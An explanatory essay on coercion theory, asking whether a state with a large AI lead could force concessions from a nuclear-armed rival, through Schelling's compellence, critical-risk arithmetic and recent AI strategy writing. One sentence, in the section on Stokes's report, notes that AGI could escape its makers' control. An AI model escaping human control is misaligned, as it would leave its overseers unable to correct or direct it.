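# Forcing Concessions from a Nuclear-Armed State: Compellence, Deterrence and an AI Lead

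## Two kinds of threat, and what a nuclear arsenal changes

In international politics, coercion means threatening harm to get another state to choose what you want. It covers two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done, such as invading a neighbour. Compellence aims to make a state do something, stop doing something or give something up, and the coercing state may already be inflicting harm when it makes the demand. Scholars have long thought that compellence is harder than deterrence, especially when the target (the state being threatened) has nuclear weapons. That judgment now matters to governments competing over artificial intelligence, because a state far ahead in AI may want to force concessions from a nuclear-armed rival.

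The word "compellence" comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. English had no counterpart to "deterrence", and in the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he offered the new word without much enthusiasm as the best he could manage. He had already distinguished coercion from brute force in the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*. He argued there that a strong enough army can seize a province without anyone's consent, but force alone won't get a government to sign a treaty or dismantle its own missiles, because those acts need its cooperation. He compared coercion to a fighter's hold that hurts a prisoner unless he walks to jail. Coercion therefore needs room for a bargain, in which giving way is better for the victim than suffering the threatened harm.

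A driver who parks across a narrow road is using deterrence, because anyone who wants to get past must choose to crash. The American garrison in West Berlin worked in much the same way during the Cold War, since Soviet troops could not take the city without attacking American soldiers. A landlord who shuts off the water until an unwanted tenant leaves is using compellence. President Kennedy used it in October 1962, when he sent the navy to stop Soviet ships and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba.

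### How the two differ in practice

Compellence is difficult first of all because the compeller has to make the first move. A driver parked across the road can wait and leave the decision to collide to whoever is coming. An oncoming driver who wants to force the parked car out of the way has to get up so much speed that he can no longer stop, early enough for the other driver to clear the road. On Schelling's account, a deterrer only promises to hurt the other side if it acts, while a compeller often has to hurt it until it acts, because starting may be the one convincing proof of commitment. This limits how large a compeller's threat can be. A deterrer can rig an explosion out of all proportion to the thing he protects, since he never has to set it off if the threat works. A compeller must choose a kind of harm that he can himself stand for as long as the pressure takes to work. Schelling's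 example is a film pirate who puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, until his mate points out that a dead man can't tell him.

Kennedy had this problem in 1962. American warnings had failed to deter the Soviet government from putting missiles in Cuba, and it could simply leave them there unless Kennedy acted. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but once the navy was in position it could wait, while the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its freighters would sail on into a collision. Schelling thought the Americans were lucky to find a compellent move with so many of the static qualities of a deterrent one.

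A compellent threat such as "get out" needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can always leave tomorrow, whereas the side that warns "if you cross this line, we shoot" is happy to wait for ever. If the deadline is too soon, the target cannot comply even if it wants to, and if it is too far off, the target has no need to. The deadline must also match the timing of the threatened action. Schelling noted that it makes no sense to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. An intense crisis therefore suits only demands that the target can meet quickly. To secure lasting good behaviour, such as never resuming some activity, the compeller needs a hostage or pledge, or a threat that it can repeat.

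A compeller must also make clear where its demands stop. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" has no natural limit. Sometimes the compeller does not know what to ask for. Schelling suspected that when the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it may not have known which kinds of northern help to the Vietcong, the insurgents in the south, mattered most, and so may have demanded a result and left Hanoi to work out how to produce it. Results are open to interpretation, and a target may try to comply and fail, or produce the result without anyone being sure that it tried.

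Every threat needs what Schelling called assurance, a promise that if the target complies, the harm will stop and no new demand will follow. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes he won't be shot if he stands still. With deterrence, this promise becomes more credible each day that he stays back and nobody fires. A compeller who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" is also promising not to ask for a second mile, but he can't show this in advance except through a long record of keeping his word. For example, once the missiles had left Cuba, the Americans might have decided they wanted the anti-aircraft batteries removed too, and continued the blockade until they were.

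Schelling's ideal compellent action would avoid this problem. Nobody, including the state that began it, could call it off, it would stop automatically when the target complied, and the target would know both facts. He admitted that international politics rarely offers such an action. More often the compeller can stop whenever it likes, which tempts the target to hold out, or can stop only by a separate decision after the target has complied, which leaves the target wondering what else the compeller will demand. Keeping the pressure close to the issue is a partial remedy. Soviet harassment of aircraft in the air corridor to Berlin makes it fairly obvious that the dispute is about Berlin, but harassment of flights over the North Pole would not have.

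Finally, compliance with a compellent threat is visible, whereas a state that yields to a deterrent threat simply doesn't act and can say it never meant to. The Soviet Union could insist that it had no designs on Western Europe, and nobody could prove that NATO had stopped it. (This also makes successful deterrence hard to count, so it is difficult to compare how often the two kinds of threat succeed.) But when Moscow withdrew its missiles from Cuba, it could hardly claim that it had been about to do so anyway. The pressure itself also makes giving way more humiliating. Schelling used the example of Guantanamo, the American naval base in Cuba. If an earthquake had dried up its water supply, the United States might have left without embarrassment, but after Fidel Castro turned the water off, leaving would have meant submission.

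Schelling presented these differences as tendencies. A state that wants a rival to stop its spy flights, for example, may have to begin the pressure itself, as in compellence, but its demand is easy to define, as in deterrence, because the flights must stop entirely. Once fighting starts, the two can become hard to tell apart. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, uses two tests to distinguish them. The first is whether the aim is to uphold the status quo, as in deterrence, or to change conduct that has already begun, as in compellence. The second is the use of force, which means that deterrence has failed but can be a limited part of compellence.

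### Hurting without winning

For most of history, a state had to beat an enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people. Schelling observed that in the First World War the Germans could not hurt French civilians decisively until they had broken the Allied lines, and the Allies faced the same obstacle in reaching German civilians. A state with nuclear weapons on long-range missiles and bombers can devastate another country without defeating its forces first, even if it is losing on the battlefield.

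This gives a weaker state a power to hurt that a stronger one cannot cancel by being stronger. When two armies fight, more tanks on one side reduce what the other side's tanks can achieve. But even if the larger state can destroy the smaller one ten times over, the smaller one can still destroy the larger one's main cities. The larger state's advantage may affect whether anyone believes the threat, but not how much damage the smaller state could do.

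A nuclear arsenal's power to deter depends on the weapons surviving an attack. Schelling gave the example of two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can kill the other, but only the slower one dies. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had made the same point to a complacent public some years earlier. A journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) supposed that the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, and still put each one's chance of surviving an attack at about one in a million. He argued that deterrence requires the ability to "strike second", and listed the requirements. The force must run safely and affordably in peacetime and survive the attack. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate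 and get the order out. The bombers or missiles must then have the range to reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A state that can clear those hurdles has a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, American planners in the 1960s took this to mean having enough weapons left after a Soviet surprise attack to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 per cent of the population. That took far fewer warheads than a plan to destroy Soviet missiles, because cities are easier to hit than hardened silos. For the same reason, a smaller nuclear power need not match a rival's arsenal so long as enough of its own gets through.

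The United States protects its nuclear weapons by spreading them among silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a rival could undo a secure second strike in three ways: by destroying the whole arsenal at once, by disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or by building missile defences good enough to make retaliation an empty threat. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought destroying the whole arsenal would be very hard even with advanced AI, since a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and the attacker would have to find every submarine. Both acknowledged that very fast progress in AI could change this. If it did, the state leading in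 AI would have less need to bargain, so the question of compellence is most interesting where the arsenal survives.

### Resolve and the shared risk of war

When two states both have secure second strikes, neither can gain almost anything by simply threatening nuclear war unless the other makes a concession. Carrying out the threat would be suicide, and the target knows that. Nuclear-armed states still press one another, and Schelling offered an explanation of how they do it.

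*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two people share a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other won't believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes much easier to believe, because he has created a risk of drowning that he doesn't fully control and that lasts until the other picks up the oars. Between states, the equivalent might be a small war, a naval confrontation or an armoured column on the road to Berlin, any of which could get out of hand through panic, a false alarm or a misread order.

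The method particularly suits compellence. A deterrer can threaten certain catastrophe because he hopes never to begin it, but a compeller has to begin, and it would make no sense to begin a catastrophe he is certain to share. He must therefore threaten only a chance of one. Schelling's figure was a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week that the enemy refuses. At that rate, the cumulative probability of disaster is nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. Both sides face the same risk, so both have a reason to settle early. Starting the process does not guarantee success, however, because the target may hold out in the hope that the compeller loses his nerve first.

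This is brinkmanship, pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. The word began as a jibe, which Arms Control Wonk (2017) traces to the politician Adlai Stevenson, after John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, had spoken of going "to the brink". Schelling gave it a more exact meaning. He described the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, with the two rivals roped together, rather than a cliff edge where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

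Resolve decides such a contest, meaning how much risk or harm a state will accept rather than give way. Each state has a critical risk, the highest chance of nuclear war at which it still prefers to stand firm. As the danger rises, the state with the lower critical risk should back down first. In the standard account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, that was the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the "balance of nerves" matters more among nuclear powers than the balance of power.

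Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), object that Schelling left people out of his account. During the Cuban crisis an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event started a war, because somebody still had to choose to escalate and nobody did. They argue that the danger that frightens a rival comes largely from leaders themselves, who may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation or misjudge an act by a subordinate. They overstate their disagreement with Schelling, who also listed panic and misunderstanding among the sources of chance. But if they are right, a would-be compeller cannot set the risk of war at a chosen level, such as 2 per cent, because it cannot control how another leader will react.

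### The AI leader

The AI leader is the state with the most capable AI and the means to use it. Its advantage would come from many uses of AI rather than one weapon. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other things, and expects its military effects to show up in intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, drones and cyber operations. Some of the leader's strengths could weaken assurance, the target's belief that compliance will end the harm. The target has less reason to believe this if AI agents carry out a punishment too fast for anyone to halt it, or if it doubts that the leader can call them off.

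States have held large advantages over nuclear-armed rivals before. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has no leverage on matters that Moscow cares about enough to raise the risk of nuclear escalation. An AI leader might have a much larger advantage. If it still cannot remove its rival's arsenal, what can it make the rival do?

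## The view that a secure arsenal defeats most demands

One school of thought holds that a state leading in AI could force very few concessions from a nuclear-armed rival, at least on anything the rival values highly. Its members accept that the lead might make the state much richer and its armed forces much better, but they doubt that the state could then dictate to a government that can still destroy its cities.

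The American political scientist Robert Jervis stated the view most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). For Jervis, the revolution was that neither superpower could any longer protect its people by winning a war, so military advantage lost much of its political use. He expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and a status quo that either side could defend fairly easily. He also expected the outcomes of disputes to have little to do with which side had more missiles or tanks.

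### From a wrestling match to an auction

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to AI in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Fearon uses the term for everything from current systems to machines far more capable than any human, so that his argument doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

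He compares a major war before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. The stronger wrestler may win even if he cares less about winning. An intense crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each state bids with the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run, or even with limited nuclear strikes. A state that has lost its tanks and aircraft can still bid. The stakes for each side therefore become "at least as important as the conventional balance of power". Unlike in an ordinary auction, the loser's bid also counts against it, because both states have already run the risk by the time one gives way.

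Fearon's example is North Korea. By his figures, it has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons let it deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

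North Korea's history is good evidence that a poor state can resist a rich one when the regime's survival is at stake, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason. Fearon notes that Seoul is so close to the border that the North could do terrible damage with conventional missiles alone. The North also held out against American pressure for years before its first nuclear test in 2006.

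Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces better at seizing or holding marginal territory, in some cases even against a nuclear-armed opponent. But he thinks a nuclear-armed target has ways to resist coercion over its "truly vital interests."

Fearon also doubts that AI could defeat a secure second strike. A disarming attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and no one could test it beforehand. A state worried about missile defences could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into its enemy's country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon concedes that such countermeasures would create new dangers.

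Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who make their case in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), also stress how certain an attacker would have to be to attempt a disarming strike. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where every Chinese nuclear weapon is, and wondered whether the president would believe it. Winter-Levy added that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well during parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s because they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, an attacker would have had to find every other Soviet weapon at the same moment.

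As long as the arsenal survives, they expect states to keep pressuring one another, but they see "an upper bound on the kinds of coercion" that are possible. Demands that affect a nuclear-armed rival's territorial integrity or the survival of its regime exceed that bound.

### Critical risk

That upper bound depends on how much risk each side will accept. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist at RAND, addressed this problem in a March 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). He treated blackmail and deterrence as a single art. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, which makes the threat hard to believe, so the threatener must make it plausible enough for the victim to comply.

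Ellsberg proposed a threshold for how plausible a threat must be, which he called the critical risk. In Ellsberg (1960), *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, he applied it to surprise attack, where it meant the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first themselves. He returned to coercion in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ellsberg (1970), *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*. He wrote that a coercer has to make the risk the victim perceives greater than the victim's critical risk, by raising the perceived risk or lowering the critical risk.

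The same reasoning works for either side in a nuclear crisis. Suppose that a state can yield or stand firm. If it stands firm, there is a probability *p* of nuclear war, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is then worth, on average,

(1 − *p*) × value of winning + *p* × value of war.

The state does better to stand firm as long as this is more than the value of yielding. Solving for *p* gives the highest risk at which that holds:

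critical risk = (value of winning − value of yielding) ÷ (value of winning − value of war).

The numerator is what the state loses by giving way when it could have won, and the denominator is what it loses if the crisis ends in war instead of victory.

Suppose nuclear war is worth minus 1,000 to each side. An AI leader demands a concession worth 10 to it, and gets 0 if it drops the demand. Its critical risk is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1 per cent. The target stays at 0 if it wins and loses 30 if it yields, so its critical risk is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 per cent. If the risk of war is between 1 and 3 per cent, the leader should drop the demand, while the target would still rather hold out.

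These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody can measure the real ones. But the comparison doesn't depend on exactly how bad nuclear war would be. If war were ten times worse for both sides, the two figures would shrink to about 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and the target would still outlast the leader. Other changes matter more:

| Change to the example | AI leader's critical risk | Target's critical risk |
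|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| The leader's economy doubles, but the stakes stay the same | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| The leader would suffer half as much in a nuclear war | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| The concession is worth 30 to both sides | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| The target demands something worth 10 to it and 30 to the leader | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Wealth and conventional strength matter in the formula only if they change one of its three values. A leader with good missile defences might expect to lose less in a war, but to match the target in this example it would have to reduce its expected losses by about two-thirds, and a secure second strike is meant to prevent that. The leader could use its wealth to compensate the target, so that the target loses less by yielding. But a very rich state may have less to gain from any single concession, which would lower the risk it is willing to run.

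In the model Schram presents in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, stronger conventional forces shift the balance of power and affect how long a war lasts, and so how likely it is to set off a nuclear exchange by accident. A stronger army may therefore change how much risk a crisis creates, but it does not change how much risk either government will tolerate.

The last row of the table shows why the same arithmetic favours deterrence. When the target tries to take something the AI leader values more than the target does, the leader is willing to run the higher risk. On this view, an AI leader should find it easy to keep what it holds and hard to extract anything more.

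But this advantage comes entirely from the assumption that the holder cares more. When the concession is worth 30 to both sides, they are nearly tied, and the formula gives no special protection to the status quo. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is one reason to expect the holder to care more, if governments are subject to it. Without a difference in stakes, the case against compellence is much weaker.

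Ellsberg used these ideas to explain a puzzle from his own work on the Cuban Missile Crisis and the American escalation in Vietnam. In both cases Washington put graduated pressure on an opponent to withdraw forces it had recently moved in. Words and naval manoeuvres were enough against the Soviet Union, the most powerful opponent in the world, but bombing failed against North Vietnam, a small agricultural country.

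Part of his explanation was that Moscow had less at stake in Cuba than the United States did, and could remove the missiles without endangering its regime. Many American officials thought the relative stakes in Vietnam were similar, but he judged them mistaken. North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been, the risk it perceived was much lower, and the United States could do little about either. Because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, its resistance is evidence that stakes matter, but not evidence about the effect of arsenals. Cuba shows that a state with nuclear weapons will sometimes comply when what is demanded is not vital to it.

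### The record of compellent threats

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, also political scientists, take the argument further in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025), and they think this is true even against states that have none. A bomb is little help in seizing a province, because it would wreck what the coercer wants. Using one would also do the coercer political and economic harm far out of proportion to the value of most demands. Outside self-defence, then, targets have good reason to think the threat is a bluff. By this logic, even the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 should have won Washington few concessions.

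They tested this on Sechser's data set of compellent threats and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They also found little evidence in their case studies that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked at 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength. He reasons that such a state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one.

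On the blog *Duck of Minerva*, Kroenig (2013) complained that some results in Sechser and Fuhrmann's online appendix implied that weaker states are better at coercion, and that threats work better against targets with nuclear weapons. He took this as proof that something was wrong with the data, while readers disputed how many of the results pointed that way. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev answered Kroenig's own study in *Survivability, Not Superiority*. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) still described the statistical work as conflicting.

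The dispute matters less for an AI leader than it appears to. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied whether a coercer's own nuclear weapons help it get its way, but an AI leader would have other ways to apply pressure, and the weapons that mattered would be the target's. The records also cover only threats that governments chose to make and crises they chose to enter. Governments often make no demand when they expect a nuclear-armed rival to refuse, so past cases cannot show what would happen if an AI leader made a demand that earlier governments had not dared to make.

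Kroenig's reasoning is more relevant because it fits the formula. Anything that makes nuclear war less terrible for the leader raises its critical risk. But if the target can still destroy the leader's main cities, the leader would need a very large reduction in harm to make up for caring less than the target does.

### If leaders do not calculate

No president in a crisis multiplies probabilities by values. Looking back at Vietnam, Ellsberg himself thought the abstract models of coercion left out so much that they were of limited use even for explaining what officials had decided, let alone for advising them. But ten years earlier he had defended simple models, arguing that officials who reject them as simplistic rely instead on much cruder ones that they never state. He claimed only that his framework was "a machine for asking useful questions".

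Even leaders who did calculate would not behave quite as the example suggests, because neither would know the other's numbers. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, modelled a crisis in which each state is unsure how resolved the other is, and found that the more resolved state does not always prevail. Suppose the AI leader, which would gain 10 from the concession, can't tell whether the target would lose 30 or only 5. A target that would lose 5 should give in once the risk passes half a per cent. Creating a risk of that size gives the leader an expected loss of about 5, which is half a per cent of 1,000. If the leader thinks the target is more likely than not to give in at that point, trying for a gain of 10 is worth the danger. A leader could therefore reasonably press a demand that turns out to be hopeless, and both countries would run the risk until it found out.

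The emotional reactions that Pauly and McDermott stress make the outcome even harder to predict. A frightened government might surrender something it had good reason to fight for, and a humiliated one might fight over something trivial. Ellsberg's lecture listed seeming or being irrational among the ways to make an implausible threat believable. This helps a reckless compeller, but the target can do it too.

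If political leaders do not calculate, we cannot rely on the prediction that a state willing to run a 3 per cent risk will outlast one willing to run 1 per cent. But the target can still destroy the leading state's cities, and the leading state still has to guess how far it can safely push. In the example, stopping too soon forgoes a gain of 10, while stopping too late may lose 1,000. Even without calculating critical risk, a prudent government would therefore stay well clear of anything the target might consider vital. It would have much less reason to hold back on minor demands, where a secure arsenal offers the target only modest protection.

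The historian Marc Trachtenberg raises a different doubt, discussed in a roundtable published by the security studies forum RJISSF. Schelling's theory depends on governments being able to lose control of a crisis, and Trachtenberg questions how often that happens. If it is rare, the states in Fearon's auction have less risk of war to bid with. That would hurt the target more than an AI leader with plenty of non-nuclear ways to apply pressure, because the target relies on the fear that a confrontation might slip into nuclear war. Without that fear, the leader could keep pushing until the target's government was ready to order a nuclear strike deliberately, knowing that the reply would destroy its own country. A government facing overthrow might reach that point, but it is much harder to believe that one would do so over a trade rule or a disputed reef.

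## The view that a large AI lead could force concessions anyway

Most of what states want from one another is more than a disputed reef and less than the overthrow of a government. Several writers on AI think a state with a large enough AI lead could win many such concessions from a nuclear-armed rival. The lead might make refusal more painful for the target, make retaliation less frightening to the leading state, or convince the target that its weapons will soon stop working.

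### Two kinds of dominance

The best-known version of the idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect its main military effect to come from speeding up every later invention.

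They describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, using weapons such as advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would escape nuclear deterrence altogether and could do as it liked with its rivals. That would take something like sensors that expose submarines and mobile launchers, or a missile defence that could stop any retaliation.

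A strategic monopoly would leave the target unable to retaliate. It is less clear whom a leader with only subnuclear dominance could subdue. A cyberweapon that wrecks power grids might help it conquer a non-nuclear state. But a nuclear-armed government could suffer the same damage and still refuse to give in, and the leader could not safely invade.

### Plans to use a lead

In 2024 two essays proposed using an AI lead as bargaining power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should first make sure it would win the race to superintelligence and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the technology in return for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner did not think China's nuclear arsenal would prevent this. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib,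 2025), he expected superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An "entente" of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Its adversaries would become more and more isolated until they were better off giving up the contest.

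*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The comparison does not cover a weaker side that has nuclear weapons. Amodei wants the democracies to share chips and chip-making machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries, so that staying outside the group becomes steadily less attractive. By September his emphasis had changed, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress in AI capabilities and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though without giving up the American lead.

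His company's paper *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) is more specific about what a lead would achieve. It describes a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and Washington has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It does not explain how this leverage would work on a government that can destroy American cities. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the export controls it recommends, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

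Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slight advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Jacob Stokes gives part of an answer in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. AGI could raise economic growth, give a state more influence over the world's information, or supply new military capabilities. It could also escape its makers' control or disrupt politics, and either could leave the leading state weaker.

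Stokes argues that AGI would not by itself give a state dominance. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to turn AGI into dominance. He adds that nobody may be able to observe when AGI arrives. That would make compellence harder, because a target that can't see how far behind it is has less reason to be afraid.

### Making refusal expensive

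The earlier example, in which the critical risk was 3 per cent for the target and 1 per cent for the AI leader, assumed that refusing did the target no harm unless war broke out. Suppose the leader can inflict harm worth 25 on a target that refuses. Holding out without war is then worth −25 to the target, only 5 better than yielding, which is worth −30. Its critical risk falls to 5 ÷ 975, or about 0.5 per cent, which is below the leader's 1 per cent. The target should now give way first, even though it still cares three times as much about the concession as the leader does.

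If the harm exceeds 30, the target does better to yield even when there is no danger of war, so the leader needs no brinkmanship. This is the best argument that an AI lead could succeed where a larger nuclear arsenal has not. The leader only has to make refusing worse for the target than conceding. It does not have to disable the target's missiles or persuade anyone that it would start a nuclear war.

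A wide lead in AI might give a state several ways to force concessions. The leading state could shut the target out of a fast-growing economy, or damage its infrastructure with cyberattacks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted online, suggests deniable automated attacks on a rival's industry and military research. It also describes a scenario in which the United States builds up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while propaganda persuades China's elite that a war there would be unwinnable. The leading state would then demand one concession at a time, each too small to fight over.

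The result generously assumes that the leader loses nothing by inflicting the harm and that the harm stops when the target complies. The table shows how the two critical risks change when these assumptions fail.

| Change to the example | AI leader's critical risk | Target's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out costs the target 25 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| The pressure also costs the leader 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
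| The target expects half the harm to continue after it yields | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| The target raises the risk of war to make the harm stop | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The last row matters most. The formula takes the risk of war as given, but the target can raise it on purpose. It could put its nuclear forces on alert, for example, or attack the ships enforcing a blockade, and demand that the pressure end. If the leader backs down, the target escapes a loss of 25, so it should be willing to run a risk of up to 2.5 per cent, while the leader will still run only 1 per cent. The harm that weakens the target's reason to hold out quietly therefore also gives it a strong reason to escalate. In Fearon's auction, a nuclear-armed state can make this bid on any important matter.

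The main disagreement is over whether the target would actually respond with nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that it might not. He is thinking of an authoritarian state attacking a democracy, though the argument also applies with the roles reversed. A drone swarm attack might be worse than a conventional attack but less terrible than a nuclear one, so an attacker could call the defender's bluff. He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment when a nuclear response would seem appropriate.

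Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They also doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect an AI leader to win many more proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions, but not to invade a state whose nuclear arsenal still works. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

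The kind of harm should matter as well. A government whose power stations are failing can plausibly warn that it may lose control of events, but a threat of nuclear war over a rival's refusal to sell something is much harder to believe. American controls on chip sales to China, which began in 2022, are the closest test. China has neither responded with nuclear escalation nor stopped competing in AI. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have smuggled chips, rented them in foreign data centres and copied the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, while Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on its own industry. This does not prove that economic pressure fails, because Washington has used the controls mainly to slow China down and has not attached them to one clear demand. It does suggest that a determined target would find ways to reduce the harm before it considered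 yielding.

Cyberattacks are a less certain way to inflict harm. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, they have done real damage but have never broadly disabled an enemy's society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its capabilities. It also argues that AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are physically cut off from outside networks. People have occasionally broken into such systems, as when the Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian plant with no internet connection and damaged its centrifuges. Past attacks by human hackers are also weak evidence about the limits of much better AI. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably compromise any computer system in the world.

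Even if he is right, the leading state would have trouble turning that ability into a threat. A government cannot know that an attack on a whole country's infrastructure will work until it tries one, and its rival may not believe in a weapon that nobody has used. A small attack to demonstrate the ability would show the target which weakness to repair.

### Having less to lose

The leader could also raise its own critical risk by reducing what it would lose in a nuclear war. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead might do this by changing what weapons cost. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. But if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leader's interceptors might cost only $100,000 while the target's missiles still cost $1 million.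 The leader could then build interceptors faster than the target could afford to build missiles.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is mental work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI removed both costs entirely, spending would fall by a factor of two or three, which is less than his example requires. He expects further savings in production and components. Star trackers, which satellites use to measure their orientation, can cost over $100,000 although their parts may cost a few thousand. But even the tenfold saving he thinks possible by the mid-2030s would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile.

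A partial shield could still matter if combined with other pressure. In the earlier example, halving the leader's losses in a war raised its critical risk only to 2 per cent. If the target would lose 15 by holding out, its critical risk would fall to about 1.5 per cent, still above the leader's original 1 per cent. The leader would need both changes to have the higher critical risk. A broad lead in AI is more likely to produce several moderate advantages like these than one decisive weapon.

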